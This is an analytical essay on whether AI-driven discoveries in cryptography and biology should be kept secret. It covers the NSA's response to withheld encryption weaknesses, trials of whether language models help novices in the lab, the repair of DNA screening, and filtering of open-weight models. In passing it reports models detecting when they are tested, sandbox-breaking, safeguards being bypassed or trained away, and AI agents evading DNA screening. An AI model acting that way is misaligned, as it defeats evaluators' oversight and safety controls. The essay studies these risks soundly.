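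Accounts of the pause conflict more seriously. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei reports the same request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The French news agency AFP wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "appeared to confirm" they were still running encryption tests (carried by Khaleej Times as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

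AFP based this on the companies' remark, which they attributed to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. That is an opinion about pauses, not a report of what the companies are doing. The companies also wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which is better evidence for AFP's reading. They could run those tests while pausing the search for new attacks, which would reconcile most of the accounts. Neither company mentioned a pause in the joint statement, and the NSA did not immediately answer Reuters or AFP.

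Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require government security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies. The rules would also let the NSA see significant code-breaking results first and would limit the ability of commercial AI models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how. The proposals would give the NSA much of the authority over private research that its director failed to get in the 1970s.

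### What outsiders worked out

The secrecy about which algorithms were weak began to fail within hours. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had published guidance telling operators which algorithms to remove, including some that websites commonly use. From that list, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

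Soghoian (2026) collects this and other clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume the findings affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that somebody had broken the elliptic curve P-256. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from that curve. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the common version of RSA.

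These clues point towards elliptic curves, but none is official confirmation. They also illustrate a problem the Department of Energy had with *The Progressive* in 1979. A government can protect people only by telling them what to stop using, which also tells attackers where to look.

Schneier cautioned that "broken" has a special meaning for cryptographers. They use it for any attack that needs clearly less work than breaking the method was supposed to take, even if nobody could carry the attack out. The best published general attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second ten trillion years. An attack that took 2^100 steps would break P-256 in the cryptographer's sense but still take about 40,000 years on that computer. An attack that took 2^80 steps would take two weeks. The companies have not said where their findings fall between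 these extremes.

VandeHei's sources told him that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They might need that power to run an attack they already have or to search for a better one. The difference matters because very few people could use an attack that needs enormous computing power each time, whereas a better method, once found, might need so little that anyone could use it.

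### The case for secrecy during migration

Replacing encryption takes years, but coordinated disclosure assumes much faster repairs. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that directs federal agencies to move certain uses of their most valuable systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Britain's NCSC asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish the move by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

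Defenders also need the details of a code-breaking attack less than they need those of a software flaw. PHP's developers had to know what was wrong to write their patch, but a bank that has to replace its elliptic curves can install ML-KEM without knowing how the attack on the curves works. Publishing the attack would therefore give attackers the method they lack while helping most defenders little.

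Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress, according to VandeHei. Sharing the results with only a few people makes theft harder, but pausing the research leaves no new results to steal. This is the best argument for stopping the research as well as hiding it, and it is strongest if the companies are ahead of everyone else and their security is poor.

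### Acting on a bare warning

An organisation can do a lot to protect itself even if it knows only that some widely used method is weak. The NSA advised operators to list everywhere they use public-key encryption and signatures, assess the risk, deal with the most important systems first, and require post-quantum methods in whatever they buy. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

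New commercial equipment for US national security systems must support post-quantum methods from 2027, and older equipment that cannot run them must be removed by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to these methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first expected. The faster schedule is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, since they know what the weaknesses are and have to pay for the work.

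A vague warning is most useful when the remedy is the same whatever the details. RSA and elliptic curves both need replacing before large quantum computers arrive, so replacing either one is not a waste of money. But the warning does not help an organisation much in deciding which to replace first. A company with a thousand systems, half using RSA and half using elliptic curves, may spend its first year replacing the less urgent half.

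The replacement could also turn out to be weak. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the real measure of readiness as the ability to change encryption methods, rather than faith in any single one. Organisations that build this ability now will spend less on the next replacement.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends combining several methods so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two methods each had a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in that time would be 1%. The real benefit is probably smaller. One of the two methods often uses elliptic curves, and if the withheld attack works against it, the combination is only as strong as the other method. An AI model good enough to break one may also be unusually good at breaking the other.

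Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, says it would be a mistake to stop the migration because of Anthropic's lattice papers. If it stopped, organisations would keep using methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

### Why recorded traffic stays exposed

Intelligence agencies can record encrypted messages and keep them until they can decrypt them, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. A recording of an internet connection includes the exchange in which the two computers agreed on a secret key. Somebody who later breaks the method used for that exchange can work out the key and read the rest. Switching to a new encryption method protects new messages but not those already recorded.

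Suppose an organisation needs m years to migrate, its messages must stay secret for s years, and a practical attack is a years away. The last message it sends under the old method must stay secret until m + s years from now, so some of its messages are at risk if

m + s > a.

If a hospital must keep its records private for 30 years and needs three years to migrate to new encryption, any attack that arrives within 33 years puts records at risk. Even if the hospital finished migrating today, records copied this morning would still be at risk for 30 years, because a patient's medical history, unlike a password, can't be changed.

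Signatures are different because an attacker who learns to forge one in 2035 gains little if every computer has stopped accepting that kind of signature by then. Devices that cannot be updated will still be at risk, because they will keep accepting signatures made with the old method.

This gives secrecy some value even after everyone has migrated. Each year that an attack stays unpublished, some of the recorded material becomes too old to matter. Software flaws, by contrast, stop being useful once owners have installed the patch.

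### The objections

Goldwasser, who teaches at MIT and has won the Turing Award, computer science's leading prize, opposes slowing research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she thinks the recent findings strengthen the case for flexible defences but do not show that current encryption is failing.

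HAWK illustrates her point. If nobody had attacked it before standardisation, someone might have found the weakness when millions of devices already depended on it. A long pause at the leading companies would stop them from testing the post-quantum standards in the same way while the world is adopting them.

Her argument is mainly against pausing research, and only partly against keeping results secret. OpenAI and Anthropic cite her while withholding their own methods, which is consistent with her argument if they keep looking for weaknesses and report them privately. However, private testing involves fewer critics. Outside cryptographers publicly assessed Anthropic's lattice papers within hours and could explain why the result was not dangerous, but nobody can do that publicly for the withheld attacks.

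Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would carry out the research American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Academics found the methods behind RSA within a few years of British intelligence doing so, which supports his view. Given this objection, secrecy is justified only if a shorter delay is worth having.

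In his own article, Soghoian is more concerned about the harm silence could do. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published a single short statement that named no algorithms. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else has to rely on hints. He fears an upgrade like the one before the year 2000 but without the years of planning, in which rushed changes could take important systems offline.

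Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports a similar mix of calm and urgency among other experts, who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Organisations could follow this advice more easily if they knew which systems were most exposed. The government could perhaps name the affected algorithms while keeping the attack secret. Much of the security industry has already guessed which ones they are, so attackers would learn less from confirmation now than they would have on 1 December.

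Other critics distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Their main example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of the random numbers that computers use to make keys. It used two fixed constants, and whoever chose them could keep a secret number that made the output predictable. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had created the flawed generator and pushed it into a NIST standard, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026), a post on a partisan blog. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a popular product. RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. NIST dropped the generator in 2014.

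In June 2015 the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to bar NIST from spending money to consult the NSA or CIA about altering cryptographic standards. Congress removed the ban from the final bill. The ban's sponsor, Thomas Massie, wrote on 5 December 2026 that AI would inevitably discover secret backdoors, if it had not already.

Dual_EC_DRBG shows that the NSA was once willing to weaken a public standard, but it is poor evidence about the new findings. OpenAI and Anthropic say these weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, which does not sound like something the NSA planted. The agency is also telling the owners of classified US systems to use post-quantum methods. If it knew those methods were weak, it would be taking a large risk with its own country's secrets.

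Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to use them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA did know, an earlier warning could have allowed a slower and cheaper migration. The British agency described the discovery as new, but this is only weak evidence that it was, since an intelligence service that had been using such an attack would have no reason to admit it.

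The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on mathematics. A rule giving the NSA first sight of every important result would worsen the agency's conflict of interest. The NSA kept the Windows flaws behind EternalBlue secret for years and disclosed them only after somebody had stolen its tools. It did better in December 2026, when, according to VandeHei, it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. An outside body with the power to order disclosure would be a more reliable safeguard than trusting the agency to disclose voluntarily.

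Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin made a practical version of the same complaint, objecting to having to make decisions for the cryptocurrency on the basis of "whisper networks". People who run such systems must choose between making an expensive change they may not need yet and trusting that nobody is hiding an attack from them.

### How the withheld attacks do on the tests

The defensive value depends on what the companies reveal. The warning is very useful to defenders because it gives organisations a reason to spend money now on work they had planned for later. A full description of the attack would add much less for most of them. It would still help specialists check whether the replacement has a related weakness and help owners decide what to replace first, but selected cryptographers can do some of that work in private. On this test, the attack itself resembles a bomb design more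 than a software flaw does, though the research that produced it remains valuable to defenders.

A code-breaking discovery could affect more systems than any flaw in one company's product, because rival products use the same mathematics. An attacker who could forge digital signatures might pass off malicious software as a genuine update, and one who could break key exchanges might read years of recorded messages. That exposure could not be undone, whereas victims of WannaCry could restore their files. As with other cyberattacks, though, deaths on a nuclear scale would require an attack on systems that keep people alive.

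The number of people who could do any of this depends on the price of breaking one key. If each key needed $10 million of computing, governments would choose a few valuable targets, and computing power would limit attacks much as plutonium limits bombs. At $100 a key, criminals could afford attacks too. The official statements give no basis for choosing between these figures.

Attackers have a larger advantage in speed here than in any earlier software case. If the attack were practical, a capable team could probably turn a published description into a working program within weeks. Defenders' official timetables run to 2030 and beyond, and some devices will need new hardware. Large technology companies can move faster, so the gap would be widest for hospitals, utilities and other organisations with old equipment and few specialists.

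Containability is the weakest part of the case for secrecy. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and VandeHei reports that Google was also making progress, to a lesser extent. This suggests that the discoveries come from the general ability of the newest models rather than from one lucky idea. Open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking. Nobody has measured their lag in this kind of mathematics, but if it is the same and the withheld findings date from about October 2026, open-weight models could make similar discoveries around May 2027.

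A mathematical idea is also easier to leak than a model's weights, because a person can remember it. In late November, a man who said he had been briefed on the lattice research posted a cryptographic fingerprint of its title, and by the next morning somebody had worked out the title.

A delay until mid-2027 would cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's own planned migrations, but not the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031. Withholding the attack until then is reasonable if the attack is close to practical, and more so if the warning leads other organisations to migrate faster. A rule that made such discoveries born secret would be much harder to justify, because it could keep restricting American cryptographers long after foreign ones had found the same mathematics.

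## Does AI that assists biological design meet the conditions?

People can't replace the human immune system the way they can, with effort, replace an encryption method they no longer trust. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a strong presumption in favour of open-source software, worries that attack will outpace defence as AI speeds up science. Even if infrastructure withstands attack, he writes, human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, thinks biological weapons are the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

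Two kinds of AI assist biological design. Language models explain published science and help people plan and correct experiments. Specialised biological models, trained on proteins or DNA instead of text, can propose new molecules. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that language models can now run some of the specialised design tools on their own, so people who could not have operated those tools may be able to use them.

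### Why biology looks like the nuclear case

A contagious disease spreads without further work by the person who released it. Suppose each infected person infects two others five days later. After 100 days there have been 20 rounds of infection, and the last round alone has

2^20, or about a million,

new cases. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but vaccines are slow too. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first regulators approved a fully tested vaccine in December. An international effort now aims to shorten that to 100 days, which in this example would still be a million cases too late. WannaCry also spread by itself, but a researcher stopped it the same evening.

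Many biological weapons are not contagious. Anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, the usual choices of would-be terrorists, do not spread significantly from person to person, so an attacker has to expose every victim. They are terrible weapons, but the comparison with nuclear bombs depends mainly on contagious agents.

Materials are also a smaller obstacle to building biological weapons than nuclear ones. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that the main obstacle is expertise, because even a non-state group can afford the laboratory. If so, expert advice from an AI model would remove most of the barrier. The essay's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax failed. The anthrax attempt failed because the cult had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

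The essay concludes that technical help would have made Aum's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That is possible, but the case also supports the more reassuring view that help would have made less difference. Aum had trained scientists, years to work in and no AI safeguards to get round, and it still made basic mistakes. Good advice would have corrected some of them, but nobody can tell how many more Aum would have made at later stages.

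### The case against alarm

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says that making a virus takes more than following a recipe. A researcher has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time, a skill that a textbook cannot fully teach, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The need for this kind of tacit knowledge also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

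When biosecurity experts told the New York Times in April 2026 that chatbots had given them alarming answers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. That argument is fair for any single fact but less convincing for an assistant that selects the relevant facts and puts them in order. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one chatbot, said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The government objected to Morland's article for a similar reason, because it thought the danger lay in the combination of facts.

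Astral Codex Ten notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. It predicts that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will react harshly after the first few deaths. The best objection, which the blog itself raises, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI advances so quickly, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. But the blog argues that AI would probably make attacks more frequent too. Relying on a small attack to come first still seems unwise when one contagious release could be a catastrophe. Ngo thinks people worry too much about terrorists and too little about a government such as North Korea's gaining the ability to kill billions.

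The same knowledge also has many good uses, whereas nuclear weapon design has no civilian use of comparable value. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed from a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, has used a biological model called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He says newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, but could also create new toxins. Similar tools may speed up the design of vaccines and tests for a new disease.

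### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Language models clearly help novices on written biology tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology difficult problems to solve at a computer. With language models they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also outscored experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

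The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one widely used test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that such results left it unclear whether a novice could do anything new in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of that question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the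 steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. The main outcome was the share who completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The difference is too small to be meaningful. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they got further through most procedures even when they did not finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

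So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. According to the trial's own power calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result still makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely. The participants also had an easier task than a terrorist would in one respect, because they worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials.

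In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, reanalysed the result using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and then join them. Under the original coding, 56 AI users had chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) had succeeded in the lab. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the 12 successes were 41% of these.

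Wrong advice therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 AI users who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded as often as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted the right plan may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only one task, and few participants completed the whole sequence.

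The biosecurity scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they and four colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so security policy should not depend on people's inexperience. Their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience deserves weight, but most of the novices in the trial failed. No published trial of comparable size has tested late-2026 models in laboratory work. In November 2026, the American developer Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 in a small trial, but participants only wrote plans and the result was not statistically significant, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

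Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level knowledge of biology could benefit more, because they ask better questions and can recognise bad answers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, they are in the Goldilocks zone.

### Where developers place their latest models

OpenAI's scale for biological and chemical risk has two main levels. A model is High if it could help people with basic training create a known threat, and Critical if it could, for example, help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, are High in biology and chemistry but Critical in hacking. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but is not confident about this.

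Anthropic similarly distinguishes two levels of capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it would in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

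Part of the evidence for that conclusion came from an exercise with expert teams, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders thought reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

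These ratings are partly precautionary. When OpenAI first treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The line below CB-2 is also uncertain. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the previous Mythos model, noted that the judgement depended heavily on exercises with human participants, which are slow and expensive to repeat. Rating models is also harder because they increasingly detect when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and Anthropic found the same trend in its own models.

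The companies now restrict access by user. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes the request to an older model, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser limits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is again Swire's information-sharing case, with the usual drawback that a student with a good idea but no institution behind her gets the weaker model.

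### A patch for DNA orders

Safeguards at some of the steps toward a biological weapon can be patched, even though human bodies can't. A design on a computer has no effect until somebody makes the DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences.

In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began to examine whether AI had made this software unreliable. AI tools can change a protein's amino acid sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. Working entirely on computers, the Microsoft team and its partners produced more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. Results varied widely between programs, and some missed many of the altered proteins.

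The team treated the gap as a zero-day vulnerability. It confidentially told DNA companies, biosecurity officials and the makers of screening software, and helped the software makers develop and test a fix. It published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* only afterwards, in October 2025. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the rewritten proteins that seemed most likely to still work.

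Even then, the published article left out the sequences and some of the code, though it explained the weakness, the tests and the results. The authors gave the missing material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, along with money to look after it. Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS, which checks who they are and what they need it for, and applies stricter conditions to the more dangerous parts. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its usual rule that authors share their data openly.

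This is coordinated disclosure under nearly ideal conditions. A handful of software makers could improve protection for many DNA companies at once, and they had the fix before the problem became public. Its limits are also familiar from software. Nobody made the rewritten proteins, so the team could only predict which ones would work. The fix does nothing at a company that does not screen its orders, and a 97% detection rate is useful only if somebody investigates the flagged orders. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for stricter screening for this reason in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The defence will also need regular updates because, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have already outperformed the median expert on tests of evading screening.

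### The bird flu papers

An earlier attempt at partial publication failed. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

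That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only ask, because no law made the results born secret. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year.

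Supporters of full publication said health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to share the full papers with people who had a good reason to read them. The government could not set up such a system quickly, partly because of export rules and freedom of information law. The findings were also hard to keep secret, since Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

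In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence even to send his manuscript to *Science*, and he applied for one under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The DNA study was easier to restrict than the flu papers. In 2025 IBBIS could hold the sensitive material, and the Microsoft team had planned the restrictions before submitting the article. In 2012 the papers were already finished, and officials were trying to create an equivalent of IBBIS in a few weeks. Even an institution like IBBIS would have solved only part of the flu problem. The people with a claim to the details worked in health agencies and laboratories around the world, many in countries with outbreaks,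 and each new reader would have made a leak more likely. They also could not have used the details to fix the weakness, as a software maker did in 2025. At best they would have had earlier warning of a dangerous natural strain, though critics doubted that the details would help with this either.

### Removing knowledge from open models

Partial publication is harder with an AI model, because dangerous and useful knowledge are mixed together in its weights. On the sharing site Hugging Face, Petropoulos and colleagues count thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material by filtering its training data.

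*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering text about biology with dangerous uses out of the training data left general ability intact and sharply reduced scores on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge, on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. A few hundred steps are often enough to undo refusal training. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool.

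*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter in ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who had suitable training text and knew how to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on specialised protein models, whose developers usually publish the weights. They trained models of up to three billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew, they became better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models improved only about 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. For some families of virus, though, the filter made almost no difference.

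Further training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose three- to sixfold between a model with 650 million parameters and one nearly five times as large, so it seems to grow roughly in proportion to size. If that held for larger models, which nobody has tested, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost several thousand dollars. A research group or a well-funded terrorist organisation could easily afford that.

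Filtering still seems worth doing, because it costs the developer little and stops people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model. People who have both can still retrain an open-weight model, so filtering does not contain it. Maiwald and colleagues mention another approach, in which a developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and removes that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced version and offer the complete one to trusted laboratories.

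### How biology does on the four conditions

How much a biological disclosure helps defenders depends on what it reveals. A method for making a disease spread more easily helps defenders a little, by improving surveillance, but helps attackers much more, so on this test it is close to bomb design. A weakness in DNA screening is more like a software vulnerability, because defenders can fix it. A model that can do advanced biology has great defensive value, because it is useful to people who design vaccines, drugs and tests. Some of the most useful protections, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, work against many diseases and do not require knowing how to make a new disease.

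A contagious agent has greater reach than any of the software attacks, and possibly greater reach than a nuclear weapon, because one release could harm people on every continent and nobody could undo the deaths. For now, the danger is limited because few people can make one. The 2025 trial suggests that AI had not greatly increased the number of complete novices who could. It is much weaker evidence about biology graduates using a 2026 model, and the corrected mistakes are a reason for concern.

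The asymmetry also strongly favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Defenders must identify the disease, develop and test a vaccine, and persuade billions of people to take it. Each dose costs money to make and deliver, unlike a copy of a software patch. AI can shorten vaccine design much more than clinical trials or manufacturing. But the attacker also has to do slow physical work, which someone with a software exploit does not.

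Containability varies more than the other conditions across kinds of biological knowledge. Information about known diseases is already in libraries, and restricting it now would mainly hinder medicine. General skill in biology will probably reach open-weight models some months after closed ones, and filtering will not delay it for long. A new design that nobody else has is a much better candidate for secrecy, if few people have seen it and no other group is about to find it. Governments can also control physical steps such as DNA orders, though less tightly than plutonium, because thousands of legitimate laboratories place them.

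## Should a general-purpose model be judged by its most dangerous use?

Unlike a DNA company, which can refuse individual orders, a developer that publishes the weights of a general-purpose AI model can't choose which uses to allow. The same file helps people write letters, patch software, break into networks and plan experiments. Withholding it because of its most dangerous use would also deprive everyone of the others.

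### One file with many uses

A government can publish what a nuclear explosion does to a city and keep the weapon's design secret, because the two can go in separate documents. Nobody can separate a model's weights that way. A model's skill at breaking into networks comes largely from the same programming ability it uses to repair them. Filtering the training data can remove some knowledge, but not a general skill that people also want the model to have.

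*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get open-weight models, alter them freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw them or see how they are used. These properties help both honest and dishonest users. Running a model locally, for example, lets a hospital analyse patients' records without sending them to a technology company, but it also lets a fraudster work without a company noticing.

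The developer of a closed model can add a filter, suspend a customer or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its safeguards away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that users can also remove safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

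Partial releases can also fail quickly. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The most dangerous use should count for much more when deciding whether to publish a model's weights than when deciding whether to offer the same model as a service, because a company that misjudges a hosted model can correct its mistake for every user at once. But a dangerous ability is a good reason to keep weights closed only if publishing them would add much to what attackers can already do, which developers have misjudged before.

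### The withholding of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would release only a much smaller version because it was concerned about malicious use. It mainly feared that people would mass-produce convincing fake reviews, comments and news articles.

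OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 1.5 billion, and used the time to study misuse with outside partners. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, testing four ideologies including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in a hundred came from the model, people would have written about five out of six of the texts it flagged.

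When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such models themselves.

Two Brown University students with no experience in language modelling, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already replicated GPT-2. They adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news model, and collected their own training text from pages that Reddit users had recommended. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, provided by Google. It argued that publishing their model was a reasonable first step towards defence, because many others could do the same and such models were the best tool for detecting generated text.

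According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, and some of them also chose a staged release. A student in Munich decided not to publish his version, according to OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Withholding it could achieve little once the Brown students had published theirs.

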